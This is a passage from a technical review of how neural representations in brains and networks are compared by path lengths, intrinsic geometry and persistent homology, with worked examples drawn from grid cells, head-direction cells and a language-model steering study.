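Here λ₁ and λ₂ are error margins, which the analyst can make arbitrarily small given enough data. The proof requires the link threshold to be at most (2/π) r₀ √(24λ₁), where r₀ is the radius of the manifold's tightest bend. On a circle of radius 1, for example, links of up to 0.70 guarantee path lengths of at least 95% of the true distance. The threshold must also be smaller than the branch separation s₀, which is roughly the narrowest gap between parts of the manifold that are far apart along it. At a true crossing this gap is zero, so no threshold meets the condition. Isomap's guarantee assumes that the data never cross, which makes any link between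 two strands an error, but in an RGDM such a link may be the finding of interest.

### Removing suspicious links

*Recovering Manifold Structure Using Ollivier-Ricci Curvature* (Saidi, Hickok and Blumberg, 2024) detects short circuits by comparing the other neighbours of each link's two ends. A link's score is 1 minus the average number of hops between the two groups of neighbours, when they are paired to make that average as small as possible. The score ranges from 1, when the two ends share their neighbours, to −2, when the link is the only connection between separate neighbourhoods. The algorithm temporarily removes all links with very low scores, then measures the shortest remaining path between the ends of each one. It deletes the link if that path is long and restores it otherwise.

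This needs more stimuli than many neuroscience experiments use. In the pinched loop, the link between 0 and 6 scores −2, but so do all twelve correct links, because neighbouring stimuli have no neighbours in common. If stimuli were sampled densely enough for each to link to two others on each side, the links along the curve would score 0 or −0.67, except close to the shortcut. The shortcut would still score −2, so it would stand out.

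In a follow-up, *EmbedOR*, Saidi, Hickok and colleagues (2025) observe that deleting links by a cut-off can miss shortcuts whose scores fall close to it. Their method keeps every link but lengthens those with low scores, so that shortest paths tend to avoid them. At one setting, a link with a score of −1 counts as 3.7 times as long as an equally long link with a score of 1. This removes the cut-off, but researchers must still choose which pairs of points to link.

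Neither method is safe for cleaning up an RGDM when the question is whether the representation crosses itself. The theory behind the 2024 algorithm assumes that the noise is less than a third of the branch separation, which rules out true crossings. In the flat 8, the strands meet at the waist while the path around either lobe is long, which is the pattern the algorithm looks for. Pruning could therefore separate strands that really do cross.

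### Infinite and zero path lengths

Lowering u makes false links rarer but also removes true ones. If no chain of links joins two groups of stimuli, the path length between them is infinite. Isomap users usually drop the points outside the largest connected piece. This is awkward when comparing two systems, because a stimulus dropped from the brain data must also be dropped from the model, and a different model might require dropping different stimuli. Ranking the path lengths avoids the infinite values by tying them all for last place, but then a narrow gap between groups has the same effect as a wide one.

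*Matrix factorisation and the interpretation of geodesic distance* (2021) recommends choosing a threshold just large enough to connect all the points, or a fixed quantile such as 5% if there are outliers. This is sensible for measuring distances but risky for studying loops. If one of the twelve gaps round the unpinched curve is 1.05 instead of 1, a threshold just above 1 connects all the stimuli through the other eleven gaps and leaves the loop open. The two stimuli on either side of the longer gap then have a path length of 11, although they are almost as close as any other neighbours. With 40 stimuli, 5% of the pairs is 39 links, which is enough to connect all the stimuli but one too few to close a loop through them.

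Sparse sampling also distorts finite path lengths. *Parallel Transport Unfolding* (2018), which proposes an alternative to Isomap, notes that shortest paths zigzag between the available points, and more so when the points are sparser. On a square grid with links only between horizontal and vertical neighbours, the path between opposite corners is 41% longer than the diagonal. A finer grid does not reduce this error if the links shrink with it. *Rehabilitating Isomap* (2020) gives a bound that explains why. If every location on the manifold is within δ of a sampled point, measured along the manifold, the path through the graph is at most ε/(ε − 2δ) times the true distance, where ε is the link threshold. For a threshold ten times δ, the excess is at most 25%. To make the lengths accurate, the sampling must therefore become finer relative to the threshold.

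Raising l causes the opposite problem from setting u low. A link no longer than l has zero weight, so any chain of such links has zero length, however many stimuli it passes through. Lin and Kriegeskorte justify zero weights as a correction for noise. This is reasonable for a single pair of stimuli, but the corrections add up along a chain. In the twelve-stimulus example, raising l from 0.95 to 1.05 reduces every path length to 0 and erases the loop.

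The thresholds that work for an RGTM are therefore unsuitable for an RGDM. With l = 0.40, the best setting for the fMRI data, 40% of the pairs of images have links of zero weight. The 62 images then have an average of about 24 such links each, so most path lengths are likely to be 0 unless the images form well-separated clusters. Lin and Kriegeskorte found that identifying network layers from RGDMs became much less accurate as l rose.

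The results of the same tests depended little on u. The paper's explanation is that a path can cover the same ground in a few large steps or many small ones. This holds only while changes in u leave the connections intact. Raising u from 1.05 to 1.15 in the unpinched loop changes only the scale, but raising it to 1.25 adds links across the waist. An analyst should therefore report how the RGDM changes over a range of u, and be suspicious of a crossing that appears only at the top of that range.

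### Dependence on the stimulus set

Adding a third stimulus can change the shortest path between two response patterns, as Lin and Kriegeskorte point out, but it does not change the distance between them if the noise estimate stays the same. For example, removing stimulus 3 from the unpinched loop lengthens the path between stimuli 2 and 4 from 2 to 10, because they are too far apart to be linked directly. Of the 55 paths among the remaining stimuli, 10 get longer, while the 55 distances in the RDM do not change.

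Adding one stimulus can shorten as many paths as moving two. Suppose a thirteenth stimulus evokes a pattern in the middle of the waist, 0.6 from the patterns for stimuli 0 and 6. This creates a path of length 1.2 between them and shortens the same 19 paths as the pinch did. Whether the new path belongs in the representation depends on the new stimulus. If it is an ordinary example of the stimuli under study, the path is a real connection that was missing from the original sample of twelve. If the original stimuli are gratings and the new one is a face, the path runs through a part of the response space where no grating evokes a pattern.

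Gaps in the stimulus set can also look like holes in the representation. An experiment with many faces and many buildings but few images in between may produce two disconnected groups or a long detour, even in an area that responds smoothly to the full range of images. Both compared systems share these gaps, but a gap may break a link in only one of them.

This also complicates the statistics. Researchers often check whether a result would hold for other stimuli by repeating the analysis on random subsets or resamples of the stimulus set. With an RDM, they can select the relevant rows and columns. Doing the same with an RGDM would keep paths that run through omitted stimuli. To see how the RGDM would look in a different experiment, they have to rebuild the graph and recompute the paths for each sample.

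### A crossing or a near miss

At a self-intersection, two clearly different stimuli evoke exactly the same response pattern. No finite amount of noisy data can establish this, because a small enough gap between the patterns would produce practically the same measurements. Noisy data can still show that two stimuli evoke different patterns, if the distance between the patterns is reliably above zero.

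Repeated measurements help with this test. In the earlier example of 100 noisy voxels, the unbiased estimate multiplies the differences from two halves of the data. With one measurement of each stimulus in each half, the estimated squared distance between identical patterns averages 0, with a standard deviation of 20. An estimate must exceed about 33, which corresponds to a distance of 5.7, to be significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test. With sixteen measurements per half, the distance needed falls to 1.4. The smallest detectable distance shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of measurements, but never reaches zero.

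A non-significant result only puts an upper limit on the gap, but that limit can be informative. If neighbouring stimuli along the curve are 10 apart and the gap at the waist is at most 1.4, the two strands nearly meet. A brain area that reads out these responses may be unable to use the remaining gap if the neurons' trial-to-trial noise is much larger than the gap. For questions about function, it may be enough to show that an observer could hardly tell the stimuli apart.

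Denser sampling addresses a different uncertainty, about what happens between the tested stimuli. In the pinched loop, neighbours are 1 apart and the gap is 0.2, so any threshold that closes the loop also links 0 to 6. With more than 60 evenly spaced stimuli, neighbours would be less than 0.2 apart, and a threshold between that spacing and 0.2 would close the loop without linking 0 to 6. At a true crossing, the link would remain at any sampling density, as long as some stimuli were close to the crossing. The experimenter can save effort by adding stimuli only around 0 and 6, but should then set u as a distance, because the extra close pairs would shift the quantiles.

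Balakrishnan, Singh and colleagues (2011), in *Minimax Rates for Homology Inference*, studied how many samples such problems require. They describe a manifold by a number τ, which is how far one can thicken it in all directions before it intersects itself. One of their arguments compares a surface like a flattened ball, whose two faces are 2τ apart, with a flattened doughnut that has the same gap between its faces and a hole of radius 4τ. The surfaces differ only near the hole, so a sample with few points from there cannot reliably distinguish them.

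The follow-up *Tight Lower Bounds for Homology Inference* (Balakrishnan, Rinaldo and colleagues, 2013) sharpened the result for noiseless data. Even the best method has a worst-case probability of error at least on the order of e^(−nτ^d)/τ^d, where n is the number of samples and d is the manifold's dimension. Halving τ therefore requires slightly more than twice as many samples for a curve and slightly more than four times as many for a surface. The proof uses a collection of small spheres, one of which may be missing, because a random sample can easily contain no points from a sphere that is present. Similarly, if the informative part of a closed curve takes up a fortieth of its length, 40 randomly chosen stimuli all miss it 36% of the time, and reducing that to 5% takes about 120 stimuli. Both papers assume that τ is above zero, which excludes true crossings, and the number of samples required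 grows without limit as τ approaches zero.

Other methods look for crossings directly. *Geometric anomaly detection in data* (2019) identifies data points near the intersection of two or more manifolds, even if none of the points lies on the intersection. For a curve, a thin ring around an ordinary point cuts the curve in two places, while a ring around a crossing cuts it in four. *Topological Singularity Detection at Multiple Scales* (2022) scores how far the surroundings of each point depart from flat space. The advantage of these methods over the RGDM is that they assess the area around a suspected crossing instead of relying on a single link. But they need several points on each strand, and if two strands pass close together without crossing, a ring wider than the gap between them also cuts them in four places.

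More stimuli or repetitions cannot compensate for unrecorded neurons. Kriegeskorte and Wei showed that adding one neuron can separate two strands that cross in the responses of the others. An fMRI voxel averages over many neurons, so it can make two distinct population responses look identical. A crossing in a recording therefore does not establish that the responses of the full population cross. In an artificial network, the researcher can read every unit without measurement noise and compute responses to as many stimuli as needed. The remaining uncertainty is about the stimuli between those tested, and researchers can sometimes work out from a layer's weights whether it maps different inputs to the same output.

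## Comparing lengths along the manifold

A path through a graph of neighbours estimates a length within the set of response patterns. Such lengths are part of the set's intrinsic geometry, which includes everything measurable without leaving the set. Its extrinsic geometry is how it sits in the surrounding space. Rolling a flat sheet into a Swiss roll changes the sheet's extrinsic geometry but not the lengths or angles along it.

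RDMs, CKA and Procrustes alignment depend on extrinsic geometry, so they treat the flat sheet and the roll as different. *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds* (Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino, 2026) argues that intrinsic geometry reveals more about what a network computes. Its method, metric similarity analysis (MSA), compares intrinsic geometry without needing a graph, because it starts from the function that turns a network's inputs into responses.

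### How a layer stretches its inputs

MSA assumes that the inputs vary along a few known coordinates. Suppose there are two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and that near some input the activities of a layer's three units change as x₁, x₁ + x₂ and x₂. The Jacobian J lists each unit's rate of change along each coordinate, with one row per unit and one column per coordinate, so its rows are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1). A small input change v changes the response by Jv, whose squared length is vᵀJᵀJv. The matrix G = JᵀJ, here with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), therefore describes how much the layer stretches any small input change.

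Raising both coordinates by 0.01 changes the three units' responses by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01, a change √3 times as long as the input change. Raising x₁ and lowering x₂ by 0.01 changes the responses by 0.01, 0 and −0.01, a change of the same length as the input change. Across all directions, √3 is the largest stretch factor and 1 is the smallest.

Now take a second layer with only two units, whose activities are x₁ and x₂. Its matrix G′ is the identity. Both matrices are 2 × 2, despite the different numbers of units, because the inputs have two coordinates. MSA looks for the directions in which the ratio vᵀGv / vᵀG′v is largest and smallest. These extremes, λmax and λmin, are the largest and smallest solutions of Gv = λG′v, and the spectral-ratio distance between the layers at this input is

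d = 1 − √(λmin/λmax)

In the example, λmax = 3 and λmin = 1, so d = 0.42. The MSA distance is the average of d over all inputs, and the MSA similarity is 1 minus this distance. For the sheet and the roll, G is the identity everywhere, so their similarity is 1.

Rotating a layer's responses leaves G unchanged. Doubling them multiplies both λs by 4, which leaves their ratio unchanged. The ratio also stays the same if the factor multiplying both λs varies from input to input. MSA is therefore unaffected when a layer represents one region of inputs more precisely, provided that the precision increases equally in all directions. MSA also cannot compare curves. If the inputs have a single coordinate, such as the orientation of a grating, G is a single number, so λmin equals λmax and the distance between any two layers is 0.

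Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino relate MSA to topological RSA through a version of CKA that weights each pair of stimuli by a Gaussian function of their distance, and so emphasises neighbours as an RGTM does. They show that with dense stimuli and a narrow Gaussian, this score also depends on the two layers' G matrices, but doesn't distinguish a change in size from a change in shape. Compared with a layer whose G is the identity, a layer that doubles lengths in one direction and halves them in the other scores 0.8, and so does a layer that doubles lengths in both directions, which only enlarges the representation. The MSA distances for these two layers are 0.75 and 0, respectively. The objection is weaker if the analyst sets the width of the Gaussian relative to each layer's own distances, since the enlarged layer would then score 1. Topological RSA does something similar by defining its thresholds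 as quantiles.

### Networks that learn in different ways

The first experiment compared "lazy" learning, in which a network's hidden layer stays close to its random starting state, with "rich" learning, in which the layer reorganises around the task. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino trained networks with 500 hidden units to report which sector of a disc a point lay in. They set the spread of the initial weights to 10 to produce lazy learning and to 0.1 to produce rich learning.

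Procrustes alignment, RSA and a nonlinear form of CKA all gave near-perfect similarity between rich and lazy networks, while MSA gave low similarity. Most of the difference came from inputs near the boundaries between sectors, where the rich networks had learned to stretch small changes in the input.

However, those three standard measures ranked the comparisons between networks in the same order as MSA, with a Spearman correlation of 1. The correlation was 0.74 for canonical correlation analysis, which looks for matching linear combinations of units, and 0.80 for linear regression. So RSA did detect the difference between rich and lazy networks, but compressed it into a narrow range near the top of its scale, where a researcher could easily dismiss it and noise in real recordings might hide it.

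In the second experiment, recurrent networks and state-space models had to remember two angles during a delay and then reproduce them. Like recurrent networks, state-space models update an internal state over time, but the ones used here had two blocks in sequence and structured initial weights. The three input coordinates were the two angles and time, so G was a 3 × 3 matrix. MSA grouped networks of the same architecture together across random initializations and separated trained networks from untrained ones. RSA separated the two trained architectures, but it rated the trained recurrent network about as similar to an untrained state-space model as to a trained one. Dynamical similarity analysis, which compares how activity evolves over time, was even less sensitive.

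The rankings from MSA correlated at 0.8 with those from RSA and with those from dynamical similarity analysis, while the latter two correlated at only 0.4 with each other. Such round numbers suggest that the rankings covered only a few comparisons. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of four items, for example, lowers its correlation with the original ranking from 1 to 0.8.

The third experiment used Stable Diffusion XL, which generates images from text by gradually removing noise. The inputs formed a two-dimensional sheet of text representations, interpolated between four prompts. Each prompt produces a distribution of images, so Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino replaced G with the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly a small change in the prompt changes that distribution. Raising the model's guidance setting makes images follow the prompt more closely. As they raised it from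 1 to 8.5, the similarity to the unguided model changed systematically. The correct similarities are unknown, and they present this result mainly as evidence that the method works on large models.

### What the method needs

MSA can also be too sensitive. Suppose a layer copies the two coordinates of a unit square but adds a fine ripple to the second, replacing x₂ with x₂ + 0.001 sin(800x₂). No response moves by more than 0.001, a change that almost any noise would hide. But the stretch along x₂ now varies between 0.2 and 1.8, and the MSA similarity to the layer without the ripple is only 0.59. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino prove that such ripples can bring the similarity arbitrarily close to zero while the Procrustes distance also shrinks to zero. They offer this as evidence that extrinsic measures miss differences, but those differences may be too small for any readout of the responses to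 use.

This matters most for brain recordings. MSA requires a differentiable function, so a neuroscientist must first fit a smooth model to the responses, which usually takes dense sampling. The proven limit on MSA's error depends on how well the slopes of the fit match those of the true function. A fit that is within 0.001 of the true function everywhere could still have the wrong slopes, as the ripple does. RSA and CKA need no such fit and, as Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino acknowledge, work well with sparse stimuli.

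Natural images have no known short list of coordinates, so to apply MSA to ResNet18, an image classifier, Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino made a two-dimensional set of images by interpolating between three photographs. The similarity between layers declined gradually with depth, but this result describes the network's behaviour only on that small set.

### Why MSA cannot detect a crossing

J describes how the response changes between an input and its immediate neighbors. At a self-intersection, two distant inputs produce the same response, and G at either input contains no information about the distance between their responses. For a curve, G is the square of the speed at which the response moves as the input changes. A circle and a figure eight of the same length, each traced at constant speed, therefore have the same G everywhere.

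One of Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino's proofs uses an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that each run from −1 to 1. The first layer maps them to a flat strip, (kπx₁, x₂, 0). The second wraps the strip k times round a cylinder, (cos kπx₁, sin kπx₁, x₂). Both layers stretch steps along x₁ by a factor of kπ and leave steps along x₂ unchanged, so G has k²π² and 1 on its diagonal for both, and the MSA distance is 0. The Procrustes distance is √(1 − 4/(k²π² + 1)), which is 0.80 for one turn, 0.95 for two, and approaches its maximum of 1 as k grows.

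They use this example to show how far extrinsic and intrinsic comparisons can diverge, and note that the wrapped sheet intersects itself. With two turns, the inputs (−0.75, 0) and (0.25, 0) evoke identical responses on the cylinder but responses 6.28 apart on the flat strip. A later stage that receives only the cylinder's responses cannot distinguish these inputs, yet MSA treats the two layers as equivalent.

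An RGDM would detect the overlap, because its graph links patterns that are close in response space, whichever inputs evoked them. The path between these two inputs would have length 0 on the cylinder. Gaussian-weighted CKA would detect the overlap too. The formula that links its score to G assumes that no two remote inputs share a response, but on the cylinder each pattern has k times as many close neighbours as on the strip. Correcting the calculation for this gives a score of 1/√k, or 0.71 for two turns, instead of 1.

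In an artificial network, a researcher can use G to compute the length of the response path as the input moves from one stimulus to another. They can then compare the shortest such length with the length of the path through the graph. If the graph path is much shorter, it includes a shortcut between responses to distant inputs. This comparison would identify both crossings and near misses.

### Path lengths in grid cells

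Path lengths can also test a theory about what a brain region represents. Grid cells are neurons that fire when an animal is at any of the points of a regular lattice of places. Grid cells in the same group, called a module, share the same lattice spacing, so the module's response pattern repeats as the animal crosses a room. Sansford, Whiteley and Rubin-Delanchy (2025), in *How high is 'high'?*, asked whether path lengths through these patterns are proportional to distances in physical space. They call two spaces isometric when all path lengths in one are proportional to the corresponding lengths in the other.

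They used an existing recording of about 150 grid cells from one module in one rat, taken while the rat explored a square enclosure. From this they selected the 15,000 moments of 10 milliseconds with the most activity. They linked each response pattern to its 10 nearest neighbours and computed shortest paths, much as Isomap does. They then plotted these path lengths against distances under three models of space. Distances are in units that make the enclosure 1.5 wide:

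| Model of space | Distance between two locations | How path length in the activity changes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Open floor | Across the enclosure | Rises up to about 0.4, falls, then rises again from about 0.8 |
| One rhombus | Within a single tile of the repeating pattern | Roughly linear up to about 0.4, then bends |
| Rhombus with joined edges | Within the tile, but a path may leave by one edge and re-enter by the opposite one | Closest to linear |

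The open floor fails because the activity returns towards its starting pattern as the rat walks in a straight line. The single rhombus allows for this repetition but cuts off the routes across its edges. On a loop of length 1, for example, points at 0.1 and 0.9 are 0.2 apart, but cutting the loop open at 0 makes them 0.8 apart. Joining the edges of the rhombus restores these routes and turns it into a torus, the shape that earlier topological analysis found in the same recording.

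The second and third models have the same local distances within the tile, so a method that compares only G could not choose between them. Their edges connect differently, and this difference in topology alone changes the predicted path lengths. Sansford and colleagues also tested the surface of an ordinary doughnut in three dimensions, which has the same topology as the third model. It fitted much worse at all three proportions they tried, because bending a tube into a ring distorts lengths. Comparing path lengths therefore revealed a difference in geometry that counting loops would have missed.

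Sansford and colleagues conclude that grid-cell activity faithfully represents distances in the real world. For a single module, this can hold only within one tile, since locations a full lattice spacing apart evoke the same pattern. The comparison is also somewhat biased toward the rhombus models, because the shape of the tile came from the neural activity itself. The plotted path lengths are averages over nearby locations, which makes any trend look cleaner.

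Noise is harder to rule out. It lengthens each hop between neighbouring patterns, so Sansford and colleagues allowed the fitted line to start above zero. But a path with ten hops includes this extra length ten times, so noise affects the slope as well. If noise accounted for most of each hop's length, path length would mostly reflect the number of hops, which depends partly on how often the rat visited each place.

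### Path lengths and a language model's answers

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, ran a similar test comparing a language model's internal activity with its answers. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the layer 28 activations over all questions with the same answer, which gave one point per day of the week, and fitted a smooth curve through the points in calendar order. They did the same for the model's outputs, which are probabilities over the seven day names plus a category for everything else.

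To measure steps between outputs they used the Hellinger distance, √(1 − Σ√(pᵢqᵢ)) for distributions p and q, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Adding up small steps along each curve gave the path lengths. The last two tasks below used words placed on a two-dimensional grid and on a cylinder, whose layout the model had to infer from a random walk between neighbouring words. The table shows how strongly two measures of distance in the activations correlated with path length in the outputs:

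| Task | Path length in activations | Straight-line distance in activations |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |
| 5 × 5 grid | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 9 × 9 cylinder | 0.99 | 0.81 |

Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that the two curves are approximately isometric. For the letters and ages, however, much of the correlation follows from fitting both curves through the points in the same order. If the gaps between neighbouring letters varied independently in the two spaces, with a standard deviation half their mean, the path lengths would still correlate at around 0.95, because letters further apart in the alphabet have more gaps between them in both spaces.

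The outputs also contain little information about longer distances. If the model gives 98% probability to the right letter and 1% to each neighbour, the Hellinger distance is 0.90 between outputs one letter apart, 0.995 at two letters and 1 at three or more. The path length keeps growing only because the fitted curve passes through every letter in between. The high correlations are therefore stronger evidence for a shared order than for matching lengths. A better test of isometry would compare the individual gaps between neighbours.

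Wurgaft and colleagues also provide evidence from interventions, which does not depend on this correlation. They replaced the model's activations with points along either the fitted curve or a straight line between the same two ends, and measured how far the resulting outputs deviated from the curve of normal outputs. For weekdays, the total deviation was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the straight line. For ages, it was 5.21 and 13.49. Moving along the curve shifted probability through the intermediate days in order, while moving along the straight line made it jump between non-adjacent days. The curve therefore passes through states that the model can use, whether or not its lengths match those in the outputs.

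Fitting a curve in a known order can also hide places where the curve nearly meets itself. Wurgaft and colleagues trained a video model on a simulated car that has to climb out of a valley, and fitted a curve through the model's activations in order of the car's position. The activations for the wall at one end and the goal at the other were neighbours, so the curve almost closed into a loop. Path lengths along the curve still put the positions in a line, because the route between the two ends had to pass through every position in between. A graph of nearest neighbours could have joined the ends directly and revealed the loop.

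### Matching models through shared anchors

Path lengths can also help translate between two models. *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations* (Yu, Inal and colleagues, 2025) describes each input by its path lengths to a fixed set of other inputs, called anchors. If an image's path lengths to three anchors are 3, 5 and 9 in one model, they should be the same in any model that has learned the same manifold, even if the manifold is bent differently. An earlier method used the angles between patterns, which bending can change.

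Finding the shortest path for every pair would be slow. Yu and colleagues instead draw a straight line between the two internal patterns, pass points along it through the rest of the network, and add up the distances between successive outputs. This can only overestimate the shortest length. To check the approximation, they encoded 100 images from each of two standard collections and compared energy, a squared version of path length, along the straight lines and the true shortest paths. With only eight points per line, the rank correlations were 0.99 for handwritten digits and 1.00 for small photographs. They also report better results than earlier methods at finding the same image in another model and at joining the first part of one network to the last part of another.

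These lengths depend on which outputs the researcher chooses. For a classifier, Yu and colleagues measure each step as a difference in class scores, so two photographs of dogs may be close even if their internal patterns are far apart. For an autoencoder, which reconstructs its input, each step is a difference between reconstructed images, so the same two photographs could be far apart.

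## Persistent homology and the counting of loops

A graph that links similar response patterns can reveal a loop, but only if the distance threshold for linking them suits the data. Persistent homology tracks loops across all thresholds and records the range over which each one exists. Its only input is a table of distances, so researchers can apply it directly to a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM).

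### Raising the threshold

The procedure starts with every point on its own and gradually raises a distance threshold. Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023), in *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*, use the standard rules, which build a structure known as the Vietoris–Rips complex:

1. Link two points as soon as the threshold reaches the distance between them.
2. Fill in a triangle as soon as all three of its sides are links.
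3. Fill in a tetrahedron as soon as all six of its edges are links, and do the same for larger groups of points.

At each threshold, the software counts the separate clusters, the loops that no filled triangles cover, and the cavities that filled triangles enclose.

The four corners of a square with sides of length 1 form four clusters at any threshold below 1. At 1 the sides become links, which leaves one cluster and creates a loop. At √2, or about 1.41, the two diagonals also become links. Every set of three corners is now a filled triangle, so the loop vanishes after a lifetime of about 0.41. The triangles must be filled for this to happen, because the six links alone contain three independent loops.

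A cavity needs at least six points. If two points lie on each of three perpendicular axes, at distance 1 on either side of a shared centre, neighbouring points are √2 apart. When the threshold reaches √2, neighbouring points link and form eight filled triangles around a hollow. The hollow fills in when the threshold reaches 2 and opposite points link.

For the earlier example of eight evenly spaced gratings on a circle of radius 1, the loop appears at a threshold of 0.77 and vanishes at 1.85, when gratings three steps apart link and form triangles that cover the centre. If the circle is squashed to a quarter of its height, eight stimuli are too few for the procedure to find the true loop at any threshold. It finds two brief loops instead, each lasting from 0.71 to 0.83.

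The counts, which mathematicians call Betti numbers, differ between many simple shapes:

| Shape | Clusters | Loops | Cavities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat sheet or solid ball | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Circle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Figure eight | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Sphere | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Torus | 1 | 2 | 1 |

One loop of the torus runs round the central hole of the doughnut and the other runs round the tube.

### Persistence diagrams and the distance between them

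A persistence diagram plots each feature as a point. The horizontal coordinate is the threshold at which the feature appears, and the vertical coordinate is the threshold at which it vanishes. The square's loop is at (1, 1.41). Features that vanish soon after appearing are close to the diagonal, where the two thresholds are equal. Some papers draw the same information as a barcode, with one bar per feature.

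The twelve-stimulus peanut shows what persistent homology adds to a single graph. Before the pinch, one loop appears at a distance threshold of 1, when neighbours link, and a second appears at 1.2, when the link across the waist splits the first in two. After the pinch, both appear at 1. If the gap at the waist narrows only from 1.11 to 1.09, the second loop appears 0.02 earlier, with no other notable change, whereas the same narrowing shortened 19 shortest paths in the RGDM.

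The standard way to compare two diagrams is the bottleneck distance. It pairs points of one diagram with points of the other, and any point may be left unpaired. The mismatch between paired points (b, d) and (b′, d′) is the larger of |b − b′| and |d − d′|. The mismatch for an unpaired point is half its lifetime, which is its distance from the diagonal by the same measure. The bottleneck distance is the smallest value that the largest mismatch can take over all possible pairings. If no entry in an RDM changes by more than ε, the bottleneck distance between the old and new diagrams is at most ε.

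Squares with sides of 1 and 1.1 have loops at (1, 1.41) and (1.1, 1.56), so their bottleneck distance is 0.14. For sides of 1 and 2, pairing the loops would give a distance of 1.41, but leaving both unpaired gives only 0.41. The bottleneck distance therefore treats the loops in these two squares as unrelated, even though the squares differ only in size. Analysts comparing systems whose distances have different units have to rescale the distances first.

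### Deciding which loops are real

Almost any set of noisy points produces some loops, so researchers need a rule for deciding which are significant. Brown and Farivar (2025), in *The topology of representational geometry*, use a bootstrap. They repeatedly resample the stimuli with replacement, compute a diagram for each sample and measure its bottleneck distance from the original diagram. Suppose 90% of these distances are below c. An error of size c could make a feature appear c too early and vanish c too late, so a feature that doesn't exist could have a lifetime of up to 2c. Only loops with lifetimes above 2c therefore count as significant. The square's loop would pass if c were below 0.21.

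Brown and Farivar applied this test to fMRI recordings of people watching films, treating each of 120 time points as a stimulus. Each diagram contained about 276 loops, and an average of 0.1 loops per diagram passed. At the 10% threshold, up to one diagram in ten may contain a false loop that passes, so about this many might pass even if none of the loops were real.

A simpler rule is to sort the loops by lifetime and accept those above the largest gap. Kang, Xu and Morozov (2021), in *Evaluating State Space Discovery by Persistent Cohomology in the Spatial Representation System*, use it to score simulations in which they know the right answer. The rule is less reliable in real recordings, because even noise has a largest gap between lifetimes. A third approach is to shuffle the data to destroy the structure of interest, then check whether the loops in the original data outlast all those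 in the shuffled data.

### A torus and its flattened copy

Brown and Farivar also constructed two sets of points with nearly identical RDMs but different topology. They sampled 1,000 points from a torus and flattened them into an annulus, a ring-shaped band. This removed the loop round the tube and left only the one round the hole. The Spearman correlation between the RDMs of the torus and the annulus was 0.986.

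Flattening removes only the height of each point. If the radius of the ring is twice that of the tube, height accounts for a twelfth of the average squared distance between points, so most distances keep nearly the same order. The relative change is large only for pairs that were one above the other, which flattening puts in the same place, and these are a tiny share of the 499,500 pairs. But if the points were responses to stimuli, the flattened system could no longer distinguish the top of the tube from the bottom.

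Like the earlier curve with a narrow waist, the example shows that a high correlation between RDMs does not guarantee a shared topology. Brown and Farivar make the stronger claim that RDMs do not encode topology, but their own method recovers both loops of the torus from the RDM alone, so the weakness is in the correlation.

The example also has no noise. A thinner tube raises the correlation between the RDMs but shortens the lifetime of the loop around the tube. Noise as large as the tube's radius could hide that loop while barely affecting the correlation.

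### The ring of head-direction cells

Head-direction cells are neurons that fire when an animal faces a particular way. Directions repeat after a full turn, so the response patterns should form a ring. Rybakken, Baas and Dunn (2017), in *Decoding of neural data using cohomological feature extraction*, looked for this ring in existing 30- to 40-minute recordings from seven freely moving mice. They smoothed each neuron's spikes with a window with a standard deviation of one second, sampled the firing rates every 25.6 milliseconds and kept the first six principal components. After thinning out the points, they selected the longest-lived loop and assigned every moment an angle based on where its response pattern lay around that loop.

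None of these steps used the animal's behaviour, yet the angles closely matched the tracked head direction. The angles also explained the neurons' activity better than the tracked direction did. In one recording, Rybakken and colleagues found 90 short periods, averaging two seconds, in which the direction decoded from the neurons seemed to drift away from the tracked one. In some other recordings, no loop stood out clearly from the noise. The match with head direction is therefore stronger evidence for the ring than the diagrams alone.

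Sleep provides a better test of whether the brain maintains the ring by itself, because in a waking animal the ring might only reflect the directions the animal faces. *Revealing neural correlates of behavior without behavioral measurements* reports one cluster, one loop and no cavities in waking and in rapid-eye-movement (REM) sleep. Hermansen, Klindt and Dunn (2024), in *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior*, also recovered the ring in slow-wave sleep, where earlier procedures had failed.

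### The torus of grid cells

The response pattern of a grid-cell module repeats along two directions in space, so the module's population activity should form a torus. Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, tested this in three rats. They recorded 7,671 neurons over four sessions and identified six modules. In each module they analysed only the cells that responded to place but not to head direction, which left 65 to 149 cells per module.

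When the rats explored a square enclosure, the long-lived features in all six modules were one cluster, two loops and one cavity, which match those of a torus. These features outlasted every feature in 1,000 shuffled datasets, in which Gardner and colleagues had shifted the cells' spike times to break the coordination between cells. The torus also appeared when the rats ran on a wheel-shaped track, where individual cells' firing patterns were less regular.

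A torus has counts of one, two and one, but so does a hollow sphere with two separate rings attached. According to *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor*, for the counts to establish that a surface is a torus, it must be two-dimensional everywhere, have no edges or crossings, and be orientable, meaning it has two distinct sides. Persistent homology does not test these conditions. Gardner and colleagues provide other evidence by using the two loops to assign each moment a position on the torus. Most cells fired around a single position, which stayed much the same between the enclosure and the track. The average correlation between a cell's two activity maps was 0.79, compared with 0.01 for shuffled cells.

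Sleep again helps to separate the brain's own structure from the animal's surroundings. The torus appeared in five of the six modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. The module that showed no torus in either kind of sleep had only 72 cells. Another module, with 111 cells, showed none in slow-wave sleep, but after sorting its cells by how they fired, Gardner and colleagues found the torus in a subset of 69 that tended to fire in bursts. This is weaker evidence than the other results because they searched the subset after finding no torus in the full module.

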